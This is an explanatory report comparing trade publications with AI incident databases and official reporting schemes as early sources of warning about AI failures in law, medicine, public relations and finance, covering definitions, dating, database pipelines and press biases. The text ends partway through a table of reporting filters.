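# Trade publications as early warning sources for AI failures in law, medicine, public relations and finance

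## What counts as an AI failure, a trade publication and an early warning

Trade publications are periodicals, news sites and newsletters for people who work in one profession or industry. American lawyers read *Law360* and the *ABA Journal*, bankers read *American Banker*, and public relations staff read *PRWeek*. In recent years, trade publications have reported failures of artificial intelligence at work, such as court filings that cite nonexistent cases, hospital software that assesses patients incorrectly, and press comments attributed to invented experts.

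Other institutions collect AI failures on purpose. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the public AI Incident Database (AIID), and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both collections draw mainly on published news. There are also official reporting schemes, through which companies or professionals file incident reports with an authority.

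An early warning is a report that reaches someone who can still prevent further harm. Trade publications might supply such warnings sooner than the databases do, or warn of different failures. No published study appears to have compared the two directly, so the evidence consists of individual cases with known dates, and what they show depends a good deal on definitions.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

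"Failure" is the loosest of the terms. It covers any case in which an AI system used at work produces or does something wrong, whether or not it harms anyone. It also has to include deliberate misuse, such as an agency using a chatbot to invent an expert, even though the chatbot is working as its makers intended.

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. An AI hazard is an event or condition in which a system could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is a failure caught before it did harm. Record-keepers roughly agree on these definitions but disagree about borderline cases. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

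The OECD requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, list four kinds:

- injury to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms is a hazard, and Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses in this category. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, so a bank's trading loss or a client's public embarrassment can qualify even if nobody was hurt.

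The AIID has a lower threshold. Its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), counts an event as an incident if an AI system played a part in it and the result was "alleged harm or near harm", whether the victims were people, their property or the environment. "Alleged" means that editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. "Near harm" means that the system set off events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped them. For example, it is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. The AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for hazards that nobody has yet tied to a particular event.

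Suppose a hospital's AI dosing tool writes ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner into a patient's chart. No alarm sounds, and a nurse prepares the injection. The patient's daughter, a pharmacist, reads the label and stops it, and a medical trade site runs the story. AIID editors could list this as an incident because a real patient was nearly injured and an outsider had to intervene. Under the OECD definition, it is a hazard because nobody was harmed. It might still appear in the OECD's monitor, which also lists hazards, but it would not count as an incident there. If the tool's own dose limit had blocked the order, the AIID would probably not list the event as an incident either.

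A similar distinction applies in legal work. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents, notices that two are fictitious and deletes them has not produced an AIID incident. Atherton and McGregor normally treat a private draft caught before use as a product error or an issue, but the same draft becomes an incident once the lawyer files it in court. The OECD wording is arguably broad enough to make the unfiled draft a hazard. A legal trade magazine could write about either case. Some of the cases found in trade publications will therefore be missing from the AIID because its rules exclude them, not because someone overlooked them.

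Wei and Heim use yet another definition, which counts both near misses and harmful events as incidents. They use "hazard" only for a condition of the system that comes before any event. Their scheme follows safety science, the study of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

In practice these distinctions are often hard to apply to a press report. In an early classification of 100 entries on the AI Incident Database site, coders marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Alleged and actual harm are also less distinct than the definitions suggest. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its events from news articles that the OECD does not independently verify, so "actual harm" in the monitor means harm that a news story described as actual.

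### Which publications count

The most useful test of a trade publication is who reads it. The NU Library's *What is a professional trade publication?* describes resources for people who work in a specific industry, whose authors include staff editors, journalists, practitioners and academics. Professional associations publish some of these resources. ASBPE, the American society for editors of such publications, also groups business, trade, association and professional titles together. The *ABA Journal*, which a bar association owns, and the commercially owned *Law360* therefore both count as trade publications.

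General business newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Australian Financial Review* do not count as trade publications, because they write for investors and for readers across many industries. This report treats the *Australian Financial Review* as general news even where its story concerns a single accounting firm and accountants were the people most interested in it.

Peer-reviewed journals also don't count as trade publications, because their articles report formal research and referees assess them before publication. Trade articles seldom report formal research and are not refereed. A journal article can still matter to the chronology as a primary record, meaning the document on which a report is based. For example, a trade story about a faulty clinical algorithm may be based on a journal article. Court orders, regulators' notices and reports of device malfunctions can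 also be primary records.

Newsletters from law firms and software vendors are harder to separate from trade publications. Their publishers sell advice or products to their readers, and an article about a rival tool's failure may be part of the sales effort. Trade publications can have the same problem. *Trade Publications*, a George Mason University Libraries guide for students, lists marketers and spokespeople among the usual authors and warns that readers may struggle to tell advertising from content. It is therefore sensible to classify individual articles where necessary, and to treat a vendor's sponsored piece as vendor material wherever it appears.

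That leaves professional blogs, which practitioners or academics write without an editor who commissions and checks the work. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors that the magazine *Reason* hosts, counts as one, though reasonable people classify such blogs differently. CUNY's *American Society of Business Publication Editors Azbee Awards* records that the ASBPE awards admit blogs alongside magazines and newsletters. Adding a source to the trade group can make the group's first report of a failure earlier but never later, so a broad definition favors the trade press.

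The same caution applies to STAT, a news site about medicine and biotechnology. It counts as a trade publication because it covers one sector and clinicians, researchers and drug-company staff form a large part of its natural audience. But many patients and general readers also use it, so a finding about medicine that rests on STAT alone is weaker.

### The dates in the life of a failure

A single failure has several dates, and much confusion about who was first comes from comparing the wrong ones. The table lists seven of these dates, using an invented court case as an example.

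| Date | What it marks | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The failure happens | 3 March: a law firm files a brief that cites three fictitious cases |
| Discovery | Someone recognises the failure | 17 March: the opposing lawyer cannot find the cases |
| First primary record | A document that discloses the failure becomes available | 20 March: the opposing lawyer's letter to the judge appears on the public docket |
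| First trade report | A trade publication runs the story | 26 March: a legal news site |
| First general news report | A newspaper or broadcaster runs it | 2 April: a national daily |
| Database entry | An incident database lists it | 20 April: AIID editors publish an entry |
| Official action | An authority acts on the failure | 15 May: the judge fines the firm |

The brief had been on the docket since 3 March, but only a reader who looked up its citations could have noticed a problem. This report therefore uses the letter's date as the date of the first primary record.

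Real cases do not always follow this order. A regulator may order a recall before any journalist hears of the problem. A trade reporter may discover the failure, so the article comes before any official document. Some failures never reach a database. Atherton and McGregor also warn that the dates of an incident, its discovery, its publication and the response to it can be months or years apart.

Lead time is the number of days by which one source made a failure public before another did. In the invented case, the legal news site led the national daily by 7 days and the AIID by 25 days, and its story appeared 50 days before the fine. The court docket led the news site by 6 days. The 23 days between the filing of the brief on 3 March and the first trade report measure how long the failure went unreported. They are not lead time, because nobody had disclosed the failure when the brief was filed.

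To compare a database entry with a trade article, a researcher needs the date the entry became public, not the date of the incident. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors date an incident by when the harmful event happened, which for a defective court filing is the filing date. The AIID page in the example would therefore carry the date 3 March. A researcher who compared that date with the trade article's date of 26 March would conclude that the database was 23 days ahead, when it was actually 25 days behind.

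The articles attached to an entry may not include the first story to appear, because editors choose the founding source for its quality and accessibility, and prefer one without a paywall where the alternatives are equally good. The OECD's planned standard form would not help much. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for an incident report, but the only date among them is that of the first known occurrence, and that field is optional.

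### Earlier, different, or acted upon

People who praise trade publications as a warning system may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that these publications report failures earlier, that they report failures other sources miss, or that somebody acts on what they report.

Trade publications and incident databases can be compared for speed only on failures that both contain. This comparison partly favours trade publications. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which examined 962 AIID incidents with 4,743 attached reports, describes the main AI incident databases as relying mainly on trade and news media. When an editor learns of an incident from a trade article, the article necessarily came first. It is still useful to measure how much earlier it appeared, and how often a general newspaper or a court document would have alerted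 the editor just as soon. AIID editors may also work directly from a court filing or a regulator's notice, so a database could in principle record a failure before any journalist reports it.

Whether trade publications report different failures is a question of coverage, the share of all failures of a given kind that a source contains. A failure that the AIID never lists has no lead time over the AIID, however early the trade story appeared. There is some reason to expect coverage to differ, because Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database may underrepresent harms that occur inside private organisations or as part of ordinary administration, where the readers of trade publications work. That makes it worth checking whether trade journalists get those stories, but it isn't evidence that they do. Any count also has to apply the same definition of an incident to trade publications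 and the AIID. Otherwise the lawyer's deleted draft would be counted as a failure that only the trade press found.

The best-known case of an early trade report that others were slow to take up did not involve AI. In the 1980s the *National Thrift News*, a weekly with 10,000 subscribers in the American savings and loan industry, covered the dealings of Charles Keating, whose bank's failure cost taxpayers $3.5 billion. Its readers had the story two years before it made national headlines, according to the University of Arkansas' *New book explores trade publication’s role in exposure of the Keating Five*, an article on a history of the affair by the journalism scholar Rob Wells. The coverage included the efforts of US senators to weaken a regulatory examination of Keating's business. Major media at first ignored it, according to the abstract of a chapter by Wells on ScienceGate. In *Wells,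 The Enforcers*, a review of the book, Weber (2021) describes politicians and regulators of the period giving in to executives' demands for lax oversight. For a long time, the paper's early coverage had little effect. The case is famous because the paper was right and the story was big, so it is a poor guide to how often trade reports are correct or important.

There is little record of what happened after AI failures. Richards and colleagues found public responses from the developers or users of the systems involved for only 5.8% of new incidents since AIID editors began tagging such responses. The figure may be low partly because editors missed some responses or did not tag them.

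A trade report is best treated at first as a signal that merits investigation but does not yet establish that a failure occurred or what caused it. If the signal proves false, it was not an early warning. When an authority acts after a trade story, the order of events alone does not show that the story prompted the action. In the invented court case, the fine came 50 days after the article, but the judge had received the opposing lawyer's letter six days before the article appeared.

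## How incident databases and official schemes learn of failures

In the invented court case, the AIID listed the defective brief 25 days after a legal news site reported it. Someone first had to read about the brief and submit the story, and an editor had to check it and write an entry. The OECD's monitor, AIM, uses software to collect news stories and language models to sort them, so nobody has to submit them. Official schemes depend on companies to report their own failures.

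### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database began as a collection of press coverage because no law required anyone to report AI failures. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, the database contains incidents notorious enough that the popular or research press covered them. A research assistant took keywords from an existing list of links, searched Google for them and read the promising results on the first three pages. This method probably missed most subscriber-only newsletters.

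Outside contributors now supply the material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions as of mid-2026. Only 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the submissions (84%), and anonymous contributors made the other 934. Most contributors happen to read an article about a failure and send it in. Some also set keyword alerts, run searches, or use language models and Google Translate to find stories in other languages.

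Whether the AIID picks up a trade exclusive therefore depends a good deal on whether one of its fairly small group of contributors reads the publication that ran it. One keen contributor who subscribes to a banking newsletter could noticeably improve the database's coverage of banks. The published figures don't include contributors' professions, so they cannot show which trades the contributors read about.

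The contributor fills in a form with the article's address, title, author, publication date and full text. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to open the source and never rely on a search-result snippet. A paywalled story therefore needs a contributor or editor with access.

An editor then searches the AIID for the people, companies, products and case names involved to check whether the event is already listed. If it is, the editor adds the article to the existing entry as another report. A new entry requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. A legal magazine column that only complains that a contract-review tool is unreliable would not qualify, because it describes no specific event.

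Atherton and McGregor rank primary public documents, such as court filings and regulators' notices, first as the founding source of an entry. Independent reports with clear sourcing come next, then specialised or local sources with facts unavailable elsewhere, and finally first-hand social media posts. A good trade exclusive could qualify as an independent report or a specialised source. Editors prefer open sources but can add a paywalled article if it contributes something unique.

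These preferences can hide the trade press's contribution. Suppose a contributor reads about a defective brief in a paywalled legal newsletter, looks up the docket and submits the judge's order instead. The entry would cite the order without mentioning the newsletter, so a researcher who counts the trade articles attached to AIID entries would miss the newsletter's role.

Some stories fit the structure of the AI Incident Database badly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes several recurring problems. Some incidents are hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, but it is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended. A widely used product can also fail many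 people in the same way, and press accounts often group these failures without the details needed to tell them apart. Other harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that they may not be visible in any individual case.

How the AIID counts repeated failures probably matters most for trade reports, since members of a profession often use the same few products. A hospital magazine might report, for example, that one billing tool has miscoded claims at a dozen unnamed hospitals. An editor might list this as a single incident if the article describes a bounded episode. If it describes only a pattern, Atherton and McGregor's rules would make it an issue. The editor would be unlikely to create twelve incidents, so a count of AIID incidents would understate the failures the magazine had reported.

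Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how long failures take to reach the AI Incident Database (AIID) after the first press report. Atherton and McGregor provide a template for a note giving the dates of an incident and its entry, but the note is optional, so the entries that include one are not a fair sample. An editor told the AIID in an interview that researching a new incident takes a lot of time, particularly finding the first date of harm and the system's developer. The workload has also grown. Booth (2026), in *TIME*, cites AIID figures showing that reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October.

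### The OECD's monitor

AIM gets its articles from Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same story into "events" and tags each event with concepts. AIM retrieves the roughly 1,000 events a day whose tags relate to AI, such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition".

A trade exclusive may well be missed at this stage. The OECD describes its sources as reputable international news outlets, and the abstract of a talk on the system, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, calls them "global mainstream media". Neither description lists the outlets, so it is unclear which trade titles are included. The OECD's methodological note *Event Registry data* defines an event as a collection of articles covering the same news, and the OECD's account of the current system also describes each AI event as containing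 multiple articles. The OECD does not state whether a single article can form an event. If it cannot, the definition implies that AIM will miss any exclusive that no other outlet follows up, however serious the failure.

Tagging could also cause stories to be missed. A trade journalist may refer to a product by its brand name and never call it AI, because readers already know what it is. Event Registry might then not tag the story as AI, though this too is a guess about how the software behaves.

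AIM then uses two language models to classify the events. GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. GPT-4o, a larger model, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models repeat this process on the text of each article, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if the models label two of its three articles as hazards. If they find neither an incident nor a hazard in any article, AIM drops the event.

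When very few articles cover an event, a single misclassified article is more likely to affect the result because there are too few others to outvote it. Paywalls may make such errors more likely. If Event Registry can collect only the opening paragraphs of a subscriber-only story, the models have to classify it without the later details. The OECD does not explain how the system handles such articles.

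Between 1% and 3% of AI events pass the filter, based on the OECD's two figures of about 10 incidents and hazards a day and an average of 30. The OECD's methodology gives no accuracy figures for the current filter. AIM used an earlier filter, a purpose-trained classifier, until November 2024. In testing, 89% of the examples that classifier flagged were real incidents (its precision), and it found 90% of the incidents in the test set (its recall). The test used 339 examples that the developers had already collected, so it did not measure how many failures the system missed because they were reported in places it never looked.

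Another model, o3-mini, then writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the system selects by each outlet's ranking in its own country. A trade publication will usually rank below the national newspapers, so once three of those newspapers have covered a story, the summary may leave out what the trade reporter knew about the product or the cause. AIM writes the summary when it adds the event, so a later trade investigation would not normally change it.

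To avoid duplicates, the system compares each new summary with those already in AIM and picks the ten most similar. It measures similarity by converting the summaries to lists of numbers and calculating how closely the lists align. The o3-mini model then decides whether the new event belongs with any of the ten. If not, AIM creates a new entry.

The system runs daily on events from the previous one to four days, and adds articles to an event for up to four days after it was first registered. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of media coverage, and warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

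In the invented court case, the legal news site published on 26 March and the national daily on 2 April. If the trade story alone could form an event, AIM would probably list the failure between 27 and 30 March. The newspaper story would then arrive too late for the window and might create a second entry, unless the comparison of summaries caught the duplicate. If the trade story alone could not form an event, AIM would list the failure from the newspaper story between 3 and 6 April, 8 to 11 days after the trade report.

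When AIM uses a trade publication's story, the publication is ahead of AIM by at most a few days. If the lead is weeks or months, AIM usually missed the trade story and picked up the failure from another source. Coverage therefore matters more than delay for AIM, whereas both are uncertain for the AIID.

AIM is much larger than the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. But many entries are duplicates or general articles about a type of harm. When they searched AIM for American cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm, they found 85 matching entries. Only four individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general articles. Their search of the AIID found only 14 matching entries, but eight of these were individual cases. The number of entries is therefore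 a poor measure of how many failures a database records. The two searches used somewhat different filters, so the results don't show that the AIID has better coverage.

Trends call for the same caution. The monthly number of incidents and hazards in AIM has been rising, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that a rise could reflect more media attention, wider use of AI or more frequent harm per use. The change of method in November 2024 also complicates comparisons over time, though the OECD is relabelling older entries with the new method.

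The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and classes each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme's share can decline while the number of stories about it grows. On AIM's front page, the OECD similarly notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A decline in health's share of AIM coverage is therefore not evidence that hospitals are having fewer failures.

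### Trade reports inside the databases

Incident databases already take in trade reports, so contrasting them with the trade press is partly misleading. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources. If a legal magazine breaks a story and an AIID contributor submits it the next morning, both the magazine and the database have worked as intended.

Someone who read trade publications directly, instead of waiting for a database to pick up their stories, would avoid the delay before entry and see stories that nobody submitted or that the software filtered out. They would lose the grouping of related articles, the check against existing entries and, for paywalled titles, free access. This comparison cannot reveal failures that never reach any publication or database.

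### Official reporting schemes

Official schemes depend less on the press because their information comes from companies. A company may learn of a failure through customer complaints or its own monitoring well before any journalist does, so in principle a regulator could have the earliest warning. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists creating an "early warning system" as the first aim of the EU's main reporting duty.

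Two of the four AI-specific reporting duties relevant here are in the EU AI Act. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The other two apply to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models under American state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The table shows the position as of December 2026, with the state deadlines as the two laws were originally signed.

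| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | How fast | Can the public see it? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish reports | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
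| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty to publish reports; the state issues anonymised summaries from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
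| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | No duty to publish reports | January 2027 |

The EU Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues complain that this leaves out many harms most people would consider serious. They describe the two state laws as narrower still, covering only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

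Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those in employment or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

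The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems but does not mention Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. Read literally, the duty has applied since August 2026, but it covers no systems because the definition does not yet apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, treats the duty as starting on the two later dates. After the postponement, it still described the Commission's guidance on Article 73 as a draft, although the consultation had closed in November 2025.

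Even after those dates, many existing tools will fall outside the scheme. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. As an exception, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that keeps using an unmodified credit-scoring tool from 2026 might therefore never generate an Article 73 report.

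The Omnibus also changes where some serious incidents are reported. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will normally report them to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. The rule for companies building on their own models does not cover certain systems that financial institutions provide or systems used in the administration of justice.

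None of the four laws would normally cover a lawyer's citation of an invented court case. The lawyer is using an AI system, not providing one, and the Act's high-risk category for justice covers tools intended for courts and dispute resolution bodies, not a law firm's research chatbot. A public relations agency that invents an expert would also fall outside it. In finance, the high-risk list includes tools that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but not trading systems. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because companies already report injuries under separate EU device rules, much as they do in the American device-report system.

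For most failures in law and public relations, then, the AI-specific schemes are no substitute for the trade press as a source of early warnings. They could become more useful for insurance and consumer credit from December 2027, but only for new or redesigned systems.

Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. This seems to conflict with *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an earlier review from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The review listed China, Brazil, Canada and the EU as having enacted or proposed guidelines for mandatory reporting. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since the list includes proposals.

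Even when a company files a report, outsiders may not find out. According to Mengesha and colleagues, EU authorities have no mandate to combine the reports they receive or share them with the public. The AI Office must publish its decision when it finds that a company has broken the rules or accepts binding commitments from one, but the decision could come long after the incident. A regulator could therefore know about a failure for months without disclosing it, and the first public account could come from a trade journalist.

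## How trade publications find AI failures, and what they leave out

To report a failure before the authorities do, trade journalists have to find it without official help. They have several ways of doing this, most of them much older than AI. *American Banker* began in 1836 as *Thompson's Bank Note Reporter*, which investigated unsafe banks and told merchants which banknotes were fraudulent (Wells, 2016, *A Reporter's Paper*, a dissertation on the *National Thrift News* and the savings and loan crisis).

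### Where the stories come from

Much of the work is reading public documents that few other people read. A legal reporter can set up alerts for court filings containing "sanctions" and "ChatGPT", and a medical reporter can read a regulator's recall notices every week. Anyone could do the same, so the specialist's advantage is mostly knowing what a document means. A general reporter might pass over a notice about a "software correction", while a reporter who covers hospital equipment may know that the software sorts scans in hundreds of emergency departments.

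Other stories come from people in the trade. Practitioners send tips about tools they use, conference speakers describe faults to colleagues, and employees leak memos and test results. Readers' letters can also connect cases. If a pharmacy magazine reports that one hospital's software miscalculated a dose, a pharmacist elsewhere may recognise the error and write to the editor. Staff at each hospital know only about their own case, but an editor with three such letters has reason to suspect the product.

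Staying on one subject also helps. Wells attributes the success of the *National Thrift News* partly to insider knowledge and years of consistent reporting on one industry. Paulette Thomas, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, thought the *Journal*'s Washington bureau had put a new person on the savings and loan beat every year since 1981.

These routines suit near misses and technical faults because trade readers use the same products. An overdose that someone stopped in time is a warning to hospital pharmacists about software they use, but a national editor would probably not cover it because nobody was harmed.

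General news seems to neglect failures of this kind. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories. The least covered category, at 9.3% of articles, was human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI and unsafe use. This category would arguably include a lawyer filing material that a chatbot made up, or a doctor accepting a program's output without checking it. The model was least accurate on this category, so the true share may differ somewhat.

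Trade publications do not necessarily fill the gap in general news. *Influence of Agricultural Trade Publications on the News Agendas of National Newspapers* (Sweeney and Hollifield, 2000) is one of the few studies to compare when trade and general publications covered the same subject. Sweeney and Hollifield examined 270 stories from 1980 to 1995 about a growth hormone that makes cows produce more milk. They expected dairy magazines to report the technology and its economic effects first. The table compares the first mentions in two newspapers (the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*), two dairy magazines and two supermarket magazines.

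| Subject | Newspapers | Dairy magazines | Supermarket magazines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hormone itself | March 1981 | December 1981 | September 1989 |
| Effect on small farms | March 1985 | February 1987 | Never |
| Possible effect on human health | June 1986 | December 1985 | May 1994 |

The newspapers covered the technology nine months before the dairy magazines did, and small farms almost two years before. The dairy magazines covered human health six months before the newspapers, and about eight years before the hormone went on sale. Early warnings of this kind matter most, but Sweeney and Hollifield had expected the newspapers to cover health first. They suggest that national newspapers have more staff, and that companies may prefer to give stories to papers that potential investors read.

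The study covered one product and a handful of titles, in a period when magazines depended on print schedules. Sweeney and Hollifield also left out publications for doctors and lawyers, which they classed as professional rather than trade titles, so the result is a better guide to finance than to law or medicine. It is still evidence against the assumption that specialists always hear first.

### Advertisers, sources and subscribers

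A specialist publication often relies on a few advertisers, which may be the same companies its reporters cover. A legal technology site, for example, might sell most of its advertising to the vendors whose products it reviews. Wells cites a 1990 survey of 190 farm journalists by Robert Hays and Anne Reisner, in which about two-thirds said advertisers had threatened their publications and about half said advertisers had withdrawn business. Daily newspapers face similar pressure. In a 1992 survey of 147 daily newspaper editors by Lawrence Soley and Robert Craig, about 90% reported attempts by advertisers to influence stories and 37% said they had given in. But a city newspaper that offends one car dealer can usually rely on other advertisers.

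Both surveys are more than thirty years old. Financial dependence also does not always silence reporters. The *National Thrift News* depended on advertising from the industry it investigated. Its editor and co-owner, Stan Strachan, had a relationship with David Paul, the head of CenTrust Bank, but still printed his reporters' unflattering findings about Paul. Paul later received an 11-year prison sentence. Wells concludes that a publication can stay independent of its advertisers if the editor gives reporters enough freedom.

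More recent research on technology news gives some grounds for concern. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that product stories dominated AI coverage, especially in two specialised technology outlets, which tended to avoid social issues. Those outlets may not be trade publications, but they probably have a similar relationship with vendors.

Reporters also depend on their sources. Someone who covers hospital software needs executives to keep talking to them, which is a reason to hold back an embarrassing story until a lawsuit or recall makes it public anyway. Trade publications could therefore give less advance warning of failures, even if they eventually report just as many. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI, notes that concern for reputation discourages businesses from disclosing AI failures, so nobody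 knows how many there are.

Some companies go further and threaten to sue, which is a serious matter for a small publisher. Charles Keating, the banker whom the *National Thrift News* investigated, was quick to sue critics and at one point retained 77 law firms.

Academic researchers are a less common source. *Absence of Trade Press Coverage of Mass Communication Academic Research* examined 2,077 articles published in five communication trade magazines between 2000 and 2010. Only 10 (0.5%) covered academic research, while 125 (6.0%) covered industry research. If other trades are similar, their magazines could easily fail to report a fault that university researchers find in a product their readers use.

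Contributed articles can play up failures to sell something, or leave them out. A hospital manager writing about the hospital's own project, for example, has little reason to mention its errors. Some contributed articles are themselves machine-written or quote experts who do not exist.

Subscribers' interests may matter even more than advertisers'. Patients, clients and borrowers seldom read the publications that cover the tools used on them. A banking magazine might report a faulty credit model as a compliance problem for the lender and write little about the people the lender wrongly refused. A study by Hollifield, which Wells quotes, found evidence that trade media may be reluctant to cover the harm that an industry's expansion does to individuals and society.

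Coverage of the dairy hormone fits this pattern. Although the dairy magazines were first to mention human health, only 28.6% of their stories on the hormone did so, compared with 65.3% of the newspapers' stories. Only 6.3% of the magazines' stories compared the effects on large and small farms, while 36.1% of the newspapers' stories did. If AI coverage works the same way, trade publications should be strongest on failures that cost their readers money and weakest on those where the tool saves readers money at their customers' expense.

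### Paywalls, language and country

Even a well-reported failure may reach few people outside the trade. The media scholar Lotz writes in *We Need to Talk About Trade Press* that journalism on the media industries has become rare outside paywalls. Paywalls also limit research. Allaham and colleagues had links to 178,172 articles but could retrieve only 31,252 (17.5%), because the rest were missing or behind payment or sign-up pages. Most specialist newsletters would probably be even harder to collect.

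The same study covered only English-language articles, and even among these, the risks discussed varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. In the United States, 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets dealt with malicious use of AI, a larger share than for any other political group of outlets.

Journalistic habits also differ between regions. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage of AI was unusually cautionary, but much of the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the generally more negative tone of North American news. An American publication may therefore be more likely than a Brazilian one to describe a similar incident as a failure. These studies deal mainly with general news, and trade publications may vary in other ways. Still, a search limited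 to American legal and medical titles would be a poor basis for claims about AI failures worldwide.

### Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis

The 2008 financial crisis led to a long argument about whether journalists had warned of it. In *Unheeded Warnings*, Roush (2009) argued that business journalists had pointed out serious problems well beforehand, but that regulators and the public paid little attention. Others thought the press had failed. The argument is mostly about newspapers and business magazines, so it applies only indirectly to trade publications.

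Both sides may be partly right, because a warning can exist without being prominent or clear. Talking Biz News' *Biz editors defend mortgage crisis coverage* (2008) reports that business editors interviewed by *Editor & Publisher* in 2008 mostly defended their work. One doubted that the mainstream press had covered the packaging of mortgages into securities, which the editor called "so institutional" and sophisticated. A mortgage trade paper would have been well placed to explain those securities, though the editor did not say whether any had.

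Tracking a problem by keyword can also mislead. A Columbia Journalism Review article counted how often the press used the term "predatory lending". Its use began to fall in 2004, just as the practice surged, and did not pass a thousand mentions until 2007, once the crisis was plain. Anyone who had monitored lending abuses by searching for that phrase would have concluded that the abuses were declining. Searches for AI failures carry the same risk if reporters stop using a word such as "hallucination".

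### How the losses multiply

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a series of six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and is detectable.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
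6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A failure has to pass all six filters, so modest losses at each one can remove nearly all failures. The table follows 1,000 failures of two kinds, using invented pass rates. Each rate is the share of the remaining failures that get through that filter.

| Filter | Fictitious cases in court briefs: pass rate | Number left | Credit tool wrongly rejects applicants: pass rate | Number left |
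|---|---|---|---|---|
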